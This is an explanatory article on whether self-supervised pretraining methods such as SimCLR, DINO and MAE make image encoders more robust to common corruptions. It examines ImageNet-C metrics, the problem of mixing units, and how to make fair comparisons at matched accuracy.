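# Self-supervised visual pretraining and robustness to common image corruptions

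## What are self-supervised pretraining and common image corruptions?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, called the image's features or representation. A classifier or a search engine can then use the vector instead of the raw pixels. Traditional training relies on human labels. People tag each photograph with the object in it, the network predicts the tag, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. Self-supervised pretraining replaces the tags with a task that a program can build from the images themselves, such as matching two altered copies of one photograph or filling in a hidden part of an image.

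Common image corruptions are ordinary kinds of damage to photographs, such as sensor noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. They differ from adversarial perturbations, which an attacker computes to fool a particular network. People can easily recognize objects under most common corruptions, but classifiers trained on clean photographs often fail. Whether an encoder that learned without labels fails less often depends on what it learned to do.

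### ResNets and vision transformers

Most of the evidence concerns two network designs. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first, the residual network, or ResNet. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each location matches each filter. ResNet-50 has 50 layers: one initial convolution, 16 blocks of three convolutions each, and a final classifier. Each block adds its result to its own input, $y = F(x) + x$, so it only has to learn a correction to that input. Without these shortcuts, a 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%), but with them it made fewer (25.0% against 27.9%). By the last block, a 224 × 224 pixel image has shrunk to a 7 × 7 grid, and averaging over the grid leaves 2,048 features.

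ImageNet, the dataset in those experiments, has 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. Self-supervised methods commonly use the same training photographs without the labels.

The vision transformer (ViT), introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, divides an image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. A 224 × 224 image becomes 196 square patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, called a token, and a learned position vector marks where the patch came from. An extra class token starts with no image content. The layers then alternate between self-attention, in which every token takes in a weighted mix of the other tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. The final state of the class token serves as the representation.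 ViT-Base has 86 million weights and ViT-Large has 307 million. "ViT-B/16" means the Base size with 16-pixel patches. Convolution combines neighboring pixels in every layer, whereas a transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Architecture may therefore affect robustness regardless of the training task.

### Contrastive learning: SimCLR

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) described SimCLR, a simple method, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Each training step starts with a batch of $N$ images (4,096 by default). SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each image, which gives $2N$ views. For each view, it takes a crop covering 8% to 100% of the image's area, resizes it and mirrors it half the time. It usually shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, sometimes removes color, and applies a Gaussian blur to half of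 the views.

The encoder turns each view into features $h$. A small additional network, the projection head, maps $h$ to a shorter vector $z$. The program then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of these vectors, $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u^\top v / (\lVert u\rVert \lVert v\rVert)$, and the results fill a matrix with $2N$ rows and $2N$ columns. In each row one entry belongs to the other view of the same image, the positive. With 4,096 images, the remaining 8,190 views count as negatives. For a view $i$ with partner $j$ the loss is

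$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1,\,k\neq i}^{2N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking out view $i$'s partner from all the other views, so the loss falls as view $i$ becomes more similar to its partner and less similar to the rest. A small temperature $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity, so the negatives that most resemble view $i$ dominate the sum. In short training runs, a linear classifier on the resulting features reached 64.4% accuracy at $\tau = 0.1$, 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

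The choice of alterations matters a great deal. Crops of one photograph tend to share a color distribution, and color histograms alone can tell images apart. Chen and colleagues suspect that a network trained only on crops uses this shortcut, which would explain why adding color distortion helped so much.

*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) had earlier proposed MoCo, which takes its negatives from a queue of features computed for recent batches, so the number of negatives no longer depends on the batch size. These features come from a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's weights.

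### Self-distillation: DINO

An encoder could match two views perfectly by producing the same output for every image, a failure known as collapse. SimCLR uses negatives to prevent this. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduces DINO, which has no negatives and needs another safeguard.

DINO trains a student network to match a teacher network of the same architecture. From each image a program cuts two large views, typically covering more than half of the picture, and several small ones. The student processes all of them and the teacher only the large ones, so the student has to infer from a fragment what the teacher computed from most of the scene. Each network outputs $K$ scores with no assigned meaning, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

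$$P_s(x') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_s(x')}{\tau_s}\right), \qquad P_t(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t(x) - c}{\tau_t}\right)$$

The loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_k P_t(x)^{(k)} \log P_s(x')^{(k)}$, summed over all pairs of a large view $x$ and a different view $x'$ of the same image. Gradient descent on this loss updates only the student's weights $\theta_s$. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training.

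Centering and sharpening keep the student and teacher from collapsing. Centering subtracts $c$, a running mean of the teacher's scores, so that no single output dominates for every image. On its own, it pushes the teacher toward equal probabilities everywhere. Sharpening makes the teacher's probabilities more peaked by using a low temperature (0.04 at first and 0.07 later, compared with 0.1 for the student). On its own, it lets one output dominate. When Caron and colleagues removed either operation, training collapsed. Averaging the teacher is just as important. With a plain copy of the student as teacher, nearest-neighbor accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, compared with 72.8% with the averaged teacher.

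Several related methods share this structure. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, in which the student passes its output through an extra predictor network and matches the averaged teacher's vector directly, without centering or sharpening. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020) introduced SwAV, which assigns the views to clusters and trains the encoder to predict one view's assignment from the other. *iBOT* (2021) combines self-distillation with masking, so the student has to reproduce the teacher's outputs for hidden patches.

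### Masked image modeling: MAE

The masked autoencoder (MAE) of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, compares no views at all. A program cuts the image into 196 patches and removes a random 75% of them. The encoder, a vision transformer, processes only the 49 that remain. A much smaller transformer, the decoder, then receives the 49 encoded patches together with 147 copies of a learned placeholder, the mask token, each marked with its position. The decoder outputs pixel values for every patch, and the loss is the mean squared error over the set $M$ of hidden patches:

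$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{D} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ contains the $D$ true pixel values of patch $i$, and $\hat{x}_i$ contains the predicted values. After training, only the encoder is kept, and it processes complete images.

The method hides a high share of the patches because neighboring patches are so similar that a network could fill a small gap by extending lines and textures. The encoder normally receives no mask tokens. When He and colleagues included them, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features fell from 73.5% to 59.6%, perhaps because real photographs contain no such tokens.

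MAE barely depends on augmentation, whereas SimCLR loses 28 percentage points of accuracy when cropping is its only augmentation. A ViT-Large pretrained using MAE without augmentation reached 84.0% on ImageNet after fine-tuning with labels, compared with 84.9% when random crops were used. Adding color changes to the crops lowered accuracy slightly. MAE encoders are therefore usually pretrained without color changes or blur, which makes them a useful contrast to SimCLR and DINO for studying where robustness comes from.

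*SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reduces the decoder to a single linear layer. It feeds the mask tokens through the encoder along with the visible patches, as *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) describes.

### How a pretrained encoder comes to classify

None of these encoders outputs object labels, so researchers have to use labeled data to measure classification accuracy. Some methods of doing this change the encoder more than others.

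Nearest-neighbor evaluation keeps the encoder frozen and requires no further training. Researchers store the features of the labeled training images, find those closest to a new image's features, and predict its class by a vote among them. Caron and colleagues found that using 20 neighbors usually worked best. A linear probe also keeps the encoder frozen, but trains a linear classifier on top, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. Fine-tuning uses labels to update all the encoder's weights from their pretrained values, so the resulting encoder reflects both pretraining and training with labels.

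The choice of evaluation protocol changes the results by more than most differences between pretraining methods. A small DINO transformer, ViT-S/16, scores 74.5% on clean ImageNet images with nearest neighbors, 77.0% with a linear probe and 81.5% after fine-tuning. The MAE ViT-Large scores 73.5% with a linear probe, 81.0% when only its last transformer block is fine-tuned and 84.9% after full fine-tuning. The protocol can also change which method ranks higher. MoCo v3, a later version of MoCo for transformers, beats MAE with a linear probe but does worse when one transformer block is fine-tuned. Kaiming He and colleagues conclude that MAE's features are strong but hard for a linear classifier to separate.

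Self-supervised and supervised encoders also differ in accuracy on clean images. A linear probe on SimCLR's ResNet-50 reaches 69.3%, while Chen and colleagues' supervised ResNet-50 reaches 76.3%. A model that starts seven points behind will usually make more errors on corrupted images too, even if corruption lowers its accuracy no more than the other model's.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard test of corruption robustness in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that produce 15 types of corruption and applied them to the ImageNet validation images.

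| Group | Corruptions and what they imitate |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light), shot noise (the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion (a moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing toward the object) |
| Weather | snow, frost (ice on a lens or window), fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion (small regions stretch or shrink), pixelation (an enlarged low-resolution image), JPEG compression |

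Each type comes in five severities, from nearly harmless to very damaging, so the benchmark consists of 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Where possible, the programs vary the damage from image to image, so that each photograph gets different fog, for example. All the images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even those meant to contain only noise also have slight compression damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich summarize a model's errors in one figure, the mean corruption error (mCE), which measures them relative to those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

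The benchmark is meant to measure how models handle corruptions they have not seen, so researchers should not train models on its 15 corruptions and should disclose it if they do. Training with cropping, mirroring and distortions outside the 15, such as uniform noise, is allowed. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

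SimCLR does not fit this rule well. Its augmentation changes brightness and contrast, two of the 15 test corruptions. It also applies Gaussian blur, which is one of the four extra corruptions and is similar to defocus blur. Chen and colleagues also tried a broader set of augmentations that adds motion blur, a third test corruption. A contrastive model may therefore score well on these corruptions because it trained on similar ones, rather than because it trained without labels.

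### Reasons to expect a benefit, and reasons for doubt

The most direct argument that self-supervised pretraining improves robustness is that it trains encoders to be invariant to image changes. SimCLR and DINO penalize an encoder when its outputs differ between two altered copies of the same image. An encoder that learns to ignore mild blur and color shifts may also ignore stronger blur or fog. It is uncertain how far this tolerance extends beyond the alterations used in training, and none of the default alterations resembles sensor noise.

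Self-supervised pretraining might also improve robustness by keeping features that label training discards. In *Lifelong Representations*, Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues (2026) review evidence that label training pulls all images of a class toward a single point in feature space. This makes the classes easy to separate, but it suppresses the variation within them and discards features that other tasks could use. Self-supervised features appear to spread over more dimensions and to depend less on the classes. An encoder that keeps several cues for the same object might still recognize it when fog or blur has destroyed one of them. This last step is conjecture, because Masip and colleagues address why networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones, not how they handle corrupted images.

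MAE's encoder is trained on only a quarter of each image's patches, and those patches are clean. Training with missing patches is a reason to expect some robustness, but it does not necessarily carry over to images in which every patch is slightly corrupted.

The main reason for doubt is that these objectives don't reward an encoder for discarding noise it never meets in training. The same is true of training with labels on clean photographs, so label-free encoders may have no advantage here. Adding noise to the augmentations would reward noise invariance, but an experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that much of that invariance could end up in the projection head, which users discard after pretraining. They added Gaussian noise to some views during SimCLR pretraining, then trained small networks to tell noisy images from clean ones. These networks were right 59.6% of the time using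 the projection head's output, where guessing gives 50%, and 99.5% of the time using the encoder's own features, which users keep. A classifier could in principle learn to ignore the information about noise in those features, but one trained only on clean images would have no noisy examples to learn from.

MAE may even encourage a model to learn fine detail, because the loss counts every pixel of the hidden patches. When He and colleagues replaced the pixel targets with a compressed summary of each patch, accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 84.9% to 84.6%. They took this small drop as a sign that fine, high-frequency detail is useful to the method. Pixel noise disturbs this same detail.

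## How is sensitivity to corruption measured and compared fairly?

Testing a model on ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates. Researchers combine them into one number in several ways, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The rankings differ mostly because some measures count every error on corrupted images, while others first subtract the model's error rate on clean images.

### Corruption error and mCE

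Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the percentage of images that model $f$ misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. To get the corruption error, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's errors over the five severities and divide by AlexNet's total:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^{f} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}$$

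Both are usually given as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Averaged over severities, AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any other baseline could be used. With a baseline that was always wrong, mCE would equal the plain average error.

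Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes how much each corruption counts. Each additional percentage point of error raises the corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness and 1.1 points for impulse noise. The measure therefore gives the most weight to brightness, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, the three corruptions on which AlexNet had the lowest error.

A model can also lower its mCE just by being a better classifier. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7 while clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute most such gains to better overall accuracy. This is not a drawback for someone who wants the fewest errors on corrupted images, but mCE alone can't show whether a training method makes an encoder resistant to corruption or just better at recognizing objects.

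### Raw error and mCE are different units

AlexNet's error averages 78.9% over the 15 corruptions, so a model's mCE is roughly 1.27 times its raw error. ResNet-50, for example, has an mCE of 76.7 but misclassifies about 61% of the images in ImageNet-C, as calculated from its error on each corruption. *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (2022) reports both accuracy and mCE for the same models, including the transformer T2T-ViT-14, which has an accuracy of 57.91% (a raw error of 42.1%) and an mCE of 53.59.

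Raw error and mCE should never appear in the same table, because two identical models could appear to differ by 11 points if one were listed by raw error and the other by mCE. By comparison, the mCEs of the five fine-tuned ViT-Base models in *MultiMAE* (2022) are all within about 6 points of each other.

Subtracting mCE from 100 doesn't give accuracy. *SupMAE* (2022), which adds labels to MAE's training, and *AEMIM* (2024), which adds adversarial examples to masked image modeling, both do this to average ImageNet-C results with accuracies on other test sets. An mCE of 50 corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%, not 50%, and SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network with an mCE of 104.4, would have a negative accuracy. The mCE figures remain comparable, but the averages have no clear meaning.

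Published papers use both units. For models trained with labels, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) and *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compare transformers with ResNets, while *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) tests a training method for classifiers. For self-supervised models, *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) introduces the ReLIC method, and *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) scales up DINO's approach to 142 million images.

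| Source | What it reports for ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | mCE and relative mCE |
| *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* | mCE and relative mCE |
| *CEB Improves Model Robustness* | Average raw error and mCE |
| *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* | Average raw accuracy and mCE |
| *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* | Raw accuracy over 19 corruption types at all severities |
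| Paul and Chen | mCE over the 15 types; also raw accuracy over 19 types at the highest severity only |
| *MultiMAE*, *SupMAE*, *AEMIM* | mCE |
| Oquab and colleagues | A column headed "Im-C", lower is better, with no unit |

The averages over 19 corruption types include the four extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning, so they aren't directly comparable to averages over the standard 15. Even two mCE figures may not be exactly comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, and it takes its AlexNet errors from a later paper.

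### Relative mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed a measure of how much worse a model gets. It subtracts the clean error from both the model's errors and AlexNet's:

$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{f}_{s,c} - E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is the average relative corruption error over the 15 corruptions. It can rank models differently from mCE, as the results for JPEG compression illustrate. Compression raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 60.7%, a rise of 17.2 points, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 46.7%, a rise of 22.8 points. ResNet-50 still classifies compressed photographs clearly better than AlexNet, with a corruption error of 77, but its error rises more, so its relative corruption error is 132. Over all 15 corruptions, its relative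 mCE is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, even though mCE had improved a lot.

A poor classifier can do well on relative mCE. One that guesses at random scores zero, since corruption can't make it any worse. The measure also depends heavily on the mildest corruptions, because it divides by AlexNet's increase in error, which is small for them. AlexNet's error rises by 13.0 points under brightness changes, compared with 48.8 under impulse noise. One extra point of error therefore adds 7.7 points to a model's relative corruption error for brightness and only 2.0 for impulse noise.

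### The relative drop

Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, use a simpler measure, the share of clean accuracy that a model loses:

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The formula needs no baseline network and works on any dataset. But it has the same weakness as relative mCE, as one of Zhong and colleagues' own experiments shows.

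They compared frozen transformers by nearest-neighbor accuracy on small datasets, including CIFAR-100, which contains 32 × 32 pixel photographs in 100 classes. Their corruptions differ from those in ImageNet-C. Gamma distortion, the only one that resembles ordinary damage to a photograph, brightens or darkens an image by changing each pixel value $x$ to $255\,(x/255)^{\gamma}$. Global shuffling cuts the image into a grid of patches and rearranges them, and local shuffling leaves the patches in place but scrambles the pixels inside each one.

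| CIFAR-100 condition | DINO accuracy | DINO drop | MAE accuracy | MAE drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.88% | – | 53.70% | – |
| Gamma 0.2 | 75.76% | 9.7% | 47.72% | 11.1% |
| Gamma 2.5 | 79.21% | 5.6% | 49.46% | 7.9% |
| Global shuffle, 4 × 4 grid | 56.81% | 32.3% | 37.18% | 30.8% |
| Global shuffle, 8 × 8 grid | 40.80% | 51.4% | 30.93% | 42.4% |
| Local shuffle, 4 × 4 grid | 36.62% | 56.3% | 29.36% | 45.3% |
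| Local shuffle, 8 × 8 grid | 44.82% | 46.6% | 34.18% | 36.4% |
| Average drop | | 33.7% | | 29.0% |

By the average drop, MAE is the more robust encoder. But it is less accurate than DINO in every row, usually by a wide margin. For local shuffling on the 4 × 4 grid, the two drops are

$$\Delta_{\text{DINO}} = \frac{83.88 - 36.62}{83.88} = 56.3\%, \qquad \Delta_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{53.70 - 29.36}{53.70} = 45.3\%$$

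DINO loses 47 points of accuracy and MAE loses 24, but DINO starts 30 points higher and finishes 7 points ahead. Damage this severe pushes both encoders toward similarly low accuracy, so the one that starts higher drops more. MAE's better average comes entirely from the shuffled images. Under gamma distortion, the only realistic corruption in the set, MAE both drops more and has lower accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unreliable when clean accuracies differ too much, so they included some models with closer accuracies. Their warning applies to the CIFAR-100 comparison of MAE with DINO, which is therefore not evidence that masked pretraining makes encoders more robust.

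### Effective robustness

It is fairer to compare a model with others of the same clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, begin with two hypothetical models. The first has 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on a harder one, and the second has 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points on the harder test, while the second loses 14.

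To put a number on this, they plot the clean and shifted accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet models, which had no special training for robustness, and fit a curve $\beta$ through them. The curve is a straight line once both accuracies are on a logit scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Effective robustness is a model's height above the curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

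Suppose standard models with 80% clean accuracy typically reach 68% on the harder test, and those with 90% reach 80%. The first imaginary model has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the second has −4 points.

High effective robustness doesn't guarantee a useful model. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations on neighboring video frames, where each network had to classify even the hardest frame correctly. These networks averaged 6.7 points above the curve, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a training method brings and is unrelated to relative mCE. They count a method as useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

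The curve also depends on the reference models and the test. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to unmodified photographs, such as a newly collected ImageNet test set, and caution that the trend may be different, and may vary with architecture, for other kinds of shift. Applying the idea to ImageNet-C requires fitting a new curve, and one fitted to convolutional networks could make transformers look more or less robust than they are.

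### What a comparison at matched accuracy must hold fixed

Comparing models with nearly equal clean accuracy avoids the need for the curve. If two models are equally accurate on clean images, the relative drop, effective robustness and average accuracy on corrupted images must all rank them the same way. Rankings by mCE and relative mCE can still differ slightly because these metrics weight the corruptions differently. Matching clean accuracy doesn't explain why one model does better, so attributing the difference to the pretraining objective requires keeping several other things the same.

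Architecture alone can produce a large gap in mCE. Paul and Chen compared a ViT-Large with a Big Transfer model, which is an enlarged ResNet. Both were trained with labels and no self-supervised pretraining, first on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes and then on the usual 1,000. Their clean accuracies were similar, at 85.15% and 84.7%, but their mCEs were 45.45 and 58.27. Some of the gap may come from the training recipe, since the models used different optimizers and only the transformer used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Architecture also matters among convolutional networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that replacing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-50, a related design, lowered mCE from 76.7 to 68.2 but clean error by only one point. The larger ResNeXt-101 lowered mCE further, to 62.2. A self-supervised transformer should therefore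 be compared with a label-trained transformer of the same size.

The two models should also have been pretrained on the same images. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that training on more diverse data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts. It did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was slightly below the curve on the new ImageNet test set. If DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million images, beats a model trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million, the data could be the reason.

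For a fair comparison, a label-trained baseline should also get the same crops, color changes and blur as the self-supervised model, especially since SimCLR's brightness changes and blur overlap with the test corruptions. In one of Hendrycks and Dietterich's experiments, adding photographs redrawn in the style of paintings to the training data of a label-trained ResNet-50 improved its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, with no change to the architecture or the use of labels.

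Training length is harder to equalize because networks learn faster from labels. Zhong and colleagues report that encoders from the same method can differ in robustness when settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the training data) differ. In another experiment, they trained the supervised network for 30 epochs, most contrastive ones for 200 and DINO for 600, because this made their accuracies on clean images roughly equal. A study may have to choose between equal training and equal accuracy. Equal accuracy is a reasonable choice for comparing robustness at matched accuracy, but training length could then explain any difference.

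Corruption results, like clean accuracy, depend on how researchers adapt the encoder. Oquab and colleagues note that their ImageNet-C results come from linear probes, while most published ones come from models fine-tuned end to end. Linear probing can itself be done in several ways. Oquab and colleagues tried 13 learning rates, features from one or four layers, and features with or without an average over the patches, for 52 combinations in all. They then kept the probe with the highest accuracy on the clean validation images. ImageNet-C is made from those same images, so this choice may make the scores slightly optimistic. A fair comparison should run the same search for each encoder.

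Input resolution is easy to overlook when comparing ImageNet-C scores. DINOv2's largest encoder, a ViT-g with 1.1 billion weights, scored 28.2 when Oquab and colleagues tested it on 224 × 224 pixel images. The same encoder scored 24.1 on 448 × 448 pixel images in the later evaluation of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. This difference of 4.1 points is larger than the 3.3 points between ViT-g and the much smaller ViT-Large in Oquab and colleagues' results. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) lists ImageNet-C scores for the three smaller DINOv2 encoders that are all within 0.1 points of those Oquab and colleagues reported.

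Doubling the resolution gives the encoder 1,024 patches instead of 256 and could lower the error in either of two ways. Enlarging the existing corrupted images makes each patch cover a smaller part of the scene and lets the encoder combine more patches. Applying the corruptions to larger images instead means that noise on single pixels or blur of a fixed width damages a smaller part of each object.

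Resolution probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 28.2 and 24.1. When Oquab and colleagues doubled the resolution, clean accuracy rose only from 86.5% to 86.7%, whereas the later evaluation gives 87.3%. That evaluation also used a different probe procedure and apparently a revised version of the encoder. The 24.1 is an mCE, but Oquab and colleagues don't name the unit of their 28.2. If it were a raw error, the corresponding mCE would be about 36, and the gap would grow to nearly 12 points. It is more likely an mCE, since a gap that large would be surprising for the same family of encoder. Either way, comparing DINOv2's score at 448 pixels with another encoder's score at 224 would be unfair.

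## Are contrastively pretrained ResNets less sensitive than supervised ones?

Most comparisons of self-supervised and supervised ResNets use the same network, ResNet-50, pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs. This removes two confounders, but the studies still disagree. One reason is that the self-supervised methods differ in robustness, with SimCLR doing badly on ImageNet-C and BYOL doing fairly well. Another is that several papers copied the supervised network's results from earlier publications instead of testing it themselves. Many of these papers also call every view-matching method contrastive, including BYOL and DINO, which have no negatives, so it is safer to go by the method's name than by the term "contrastive".

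### Twelve distortions and 24 supervised networks

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, tested eight self-supervised ResNet-50s on 12 kinds of distorted images that people had classified in earlier experiments. All eight were trained with contrastive methods: one each with InsDis, PIRL, MoCo, MoCo v2 and InfoMin, and three of different widths with SimCLR. They compared these with the 24 supervised networks in a standard software library, which ranged from AlexNet to wide ResNets.

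The results for the first five models fell well within the range of the supervised networks. SimCLR did much better than all the supervised networks on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, which removes coarse layout and leaves fine detail. On uniform noise, it came close to human accuracy.

The supervised range is wide because it includes AlexNet, which makes nearly twice as many errors on clean images as a supervised ResNet-50. A self-supervised ResNet-50 could be several points better or worse than a supervised one and still fall inside the range, so the experiment is evidence against a large, general benefit but can't detect a small one. SimCLR's result on low contrast is less surprising because its color distortion changes contrast during training. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether the objective or the augmentations produced SimCLR's gains.

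They also asked whether the two kinds of network fail on the same images. Two models with similar accuracy will agree on many images by luck, so the measure they used, error consistency, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). If they actually agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

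Consistency between self-supervised and supervised networks was as high as consistency within either group, and much higher than between networks and people. The test images were silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, so this result may not hold for noise or blur. A smaller comparison suggests a similar overlap for noise, though. As uniform noise increased, each network moved toward giving a single answer for nearly every image: "knife" for the supervised ResNet-50 and "clock" for InsDis, MoCo v2 and the widest SimCLR. This happened even though SimCLR was the most noise-resistant model of the group. People, by contrast, spread their mistakes over the categories. Most of the self-supervised networks also shared the supervised networks' bias toward texture.

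### Smaller drops, but mostly on shuffled images

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* by Zhong and colleagues provides the most favorable evidence for self-supervised ResNets. They downloaded ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, froze them and measured nearest-neighbor accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (another set of small photographs), and two datasets of cars and aircraft labeled by model. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that each encoder lost, averaged over six corruptions. Barlow Twins trains features to carry little redundant information, and DeepCluster-v2 uses clustering, as SwAV does.

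| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Average drop | Aircraft | Cars | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, model A | 76.1% | 39.8% | 39.9% | 51.2% | 31.0% | 45.3% | 31.5% |
| Supervised, model B | 75.5% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 53.2% | 31.9% | 47.2% | 32.1% |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 75.2% | 36.0% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 28.5% | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| SwAV | 74.9% | 34.5% | 36.3% | 41.4% | 28.6% | 39.3% | 26.8% |
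| Barlow Twins | 73.5% | 34.7% | 34.4% | 43.0% | 29.7% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| BYOL | 72.3% | 35.6% | 33.8% | 42.9% | 29.0% | 43.0% | 29.3% |
| SimCLR v2 | 71.0% | 36.5% | 31.7% | 43.0% | 30.8% | 45.4% | 31.5% |

SwAV and DeepCluster-v2 are within a point of supervised model B on clean ImageNet, and they lose less accuracy under corruption on all five datasets. These tests don't measure robustness to ImageNet-C, however, because four of the six corruptions shuffle patches or pixels and the other two are strong gamma changes.

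The encoders are also less closely matched than the ImageNet column suggests, because the drops were measured on other datasets, where their accuracies on uncorrupted images may be quite different. This matters for SimCLR v2, which drops almost exactly as much as supervised model A on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Its smaller average drop comes entirely from cars and aircraft.

For ResNets, the table doesn't separate gamma changes from shuffling. Zhong and colleagues report the two separately for vision transformers, and the self-supervised model has only a small advantage under gamma changes, the realistic corruption. On uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images, DINO's accuracy is 96.7% and that of DeiT, a transformer trained with labels, is 95.4%. Under the stronger brightening, DINO loses 4.0% of its accuracy and DeiT loses 4.9%. When pixels are shuffled within patches on a 4 × 4 grid, the losses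 are 37.1% and 44.3%. If ResNets behave in the same way, most of the gap in the table reflects tolerance of scrambled images, which few users need.

### An ImageNet-C advantage that comes from mixed units

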